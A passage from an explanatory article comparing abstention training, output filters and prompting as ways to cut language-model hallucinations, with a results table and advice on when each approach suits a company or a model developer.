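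| Remedy | Compared with | Errors removed | Correct answers lost | Errors removed per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training, Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | No extra training | 61% | 3% | 30 |
| Abstention training, Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | Accuracy-only training | 68% | 16% | 7.5 |
| Abstention training, Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Accuracy-only training | 82% | 35% | 5.8 |
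| Ask-twice filter, GPT-5 | No filter | 68% | 14% | 4.3 |
| Ask-twice filter, Claude Opus 4.5 | No filter | 33% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Spectral filter, Mistral 7B tool calls | No filter | 82% | 14% | 1.5 |

The two percentage columns give a fairer comparison than the last column, which favours training but depends heavily on how many errors each model made to begin with. Llama was wrong more often than right, so withholding its answers at random would have removed more than one error per correct answer lost. Only about a fifth of Mistral's tool calls were hallucinated, so even a good filter had few errors to find.

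Abstention training has not yet been shown to choose what to withhold any better than a simple filter does. It looks far better than any filter in the first row, but it also taught Llama to answer this kind of question better, which replaced some of the correct answers lost by abstaining. When abstention training is compared with accuracy-only training, which had the same benefit, the result is almost the same as for the ask-twice filter on GPT-5.

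Results from Wei and colleagues support this. When they took the majority answer from several samples of Llama without further training, errors fell while accuracy and abstentions rose. The model already had a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and training on accuracy weakened it.

Prompting takes even less effort. In Cormier's test, a plain instruction to be concise and truthful cut one model's hallucinations by 14 points, so training and filters should both have to outperform a good prompt.

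### When is each worth using?

A filter suits a company that uses someone else's model. The company can check the finished text without access to the weights, turn the filter off if it causes trouble, and set different thresholds for medical questions and film trivia. The company also keeps control when the developer releases a new version. A service that relied on Mythos 5 to abstain would get more wrong answers from Mythos 5.1, and a filter could withhold some of them.

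Training suits a developer who will serve the same model to millions of people. It takes a lot of computation once but adds none to each answer, while the ask-twice filter doubles the computation per answer. Training can also improve the answers. When Llama was given documents, its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% after training, even though it abstained more. But any harm training does, such as I-don't-know tuning's effect on arithmetic, reaches every user, and undoing it means restoring the old weights or training again.

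Training and filtering can also work together. A developer could train a model to give an accurate confidence level with each answer, and each customer could then withhold answers below its own threshold, which might be 95% for a pharmacy and 50% for a quiz app. The pharmacy would first need to check that, on its own questions, about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, because confidence levels trained on trivia may be badly wrong for questions about drug doses.
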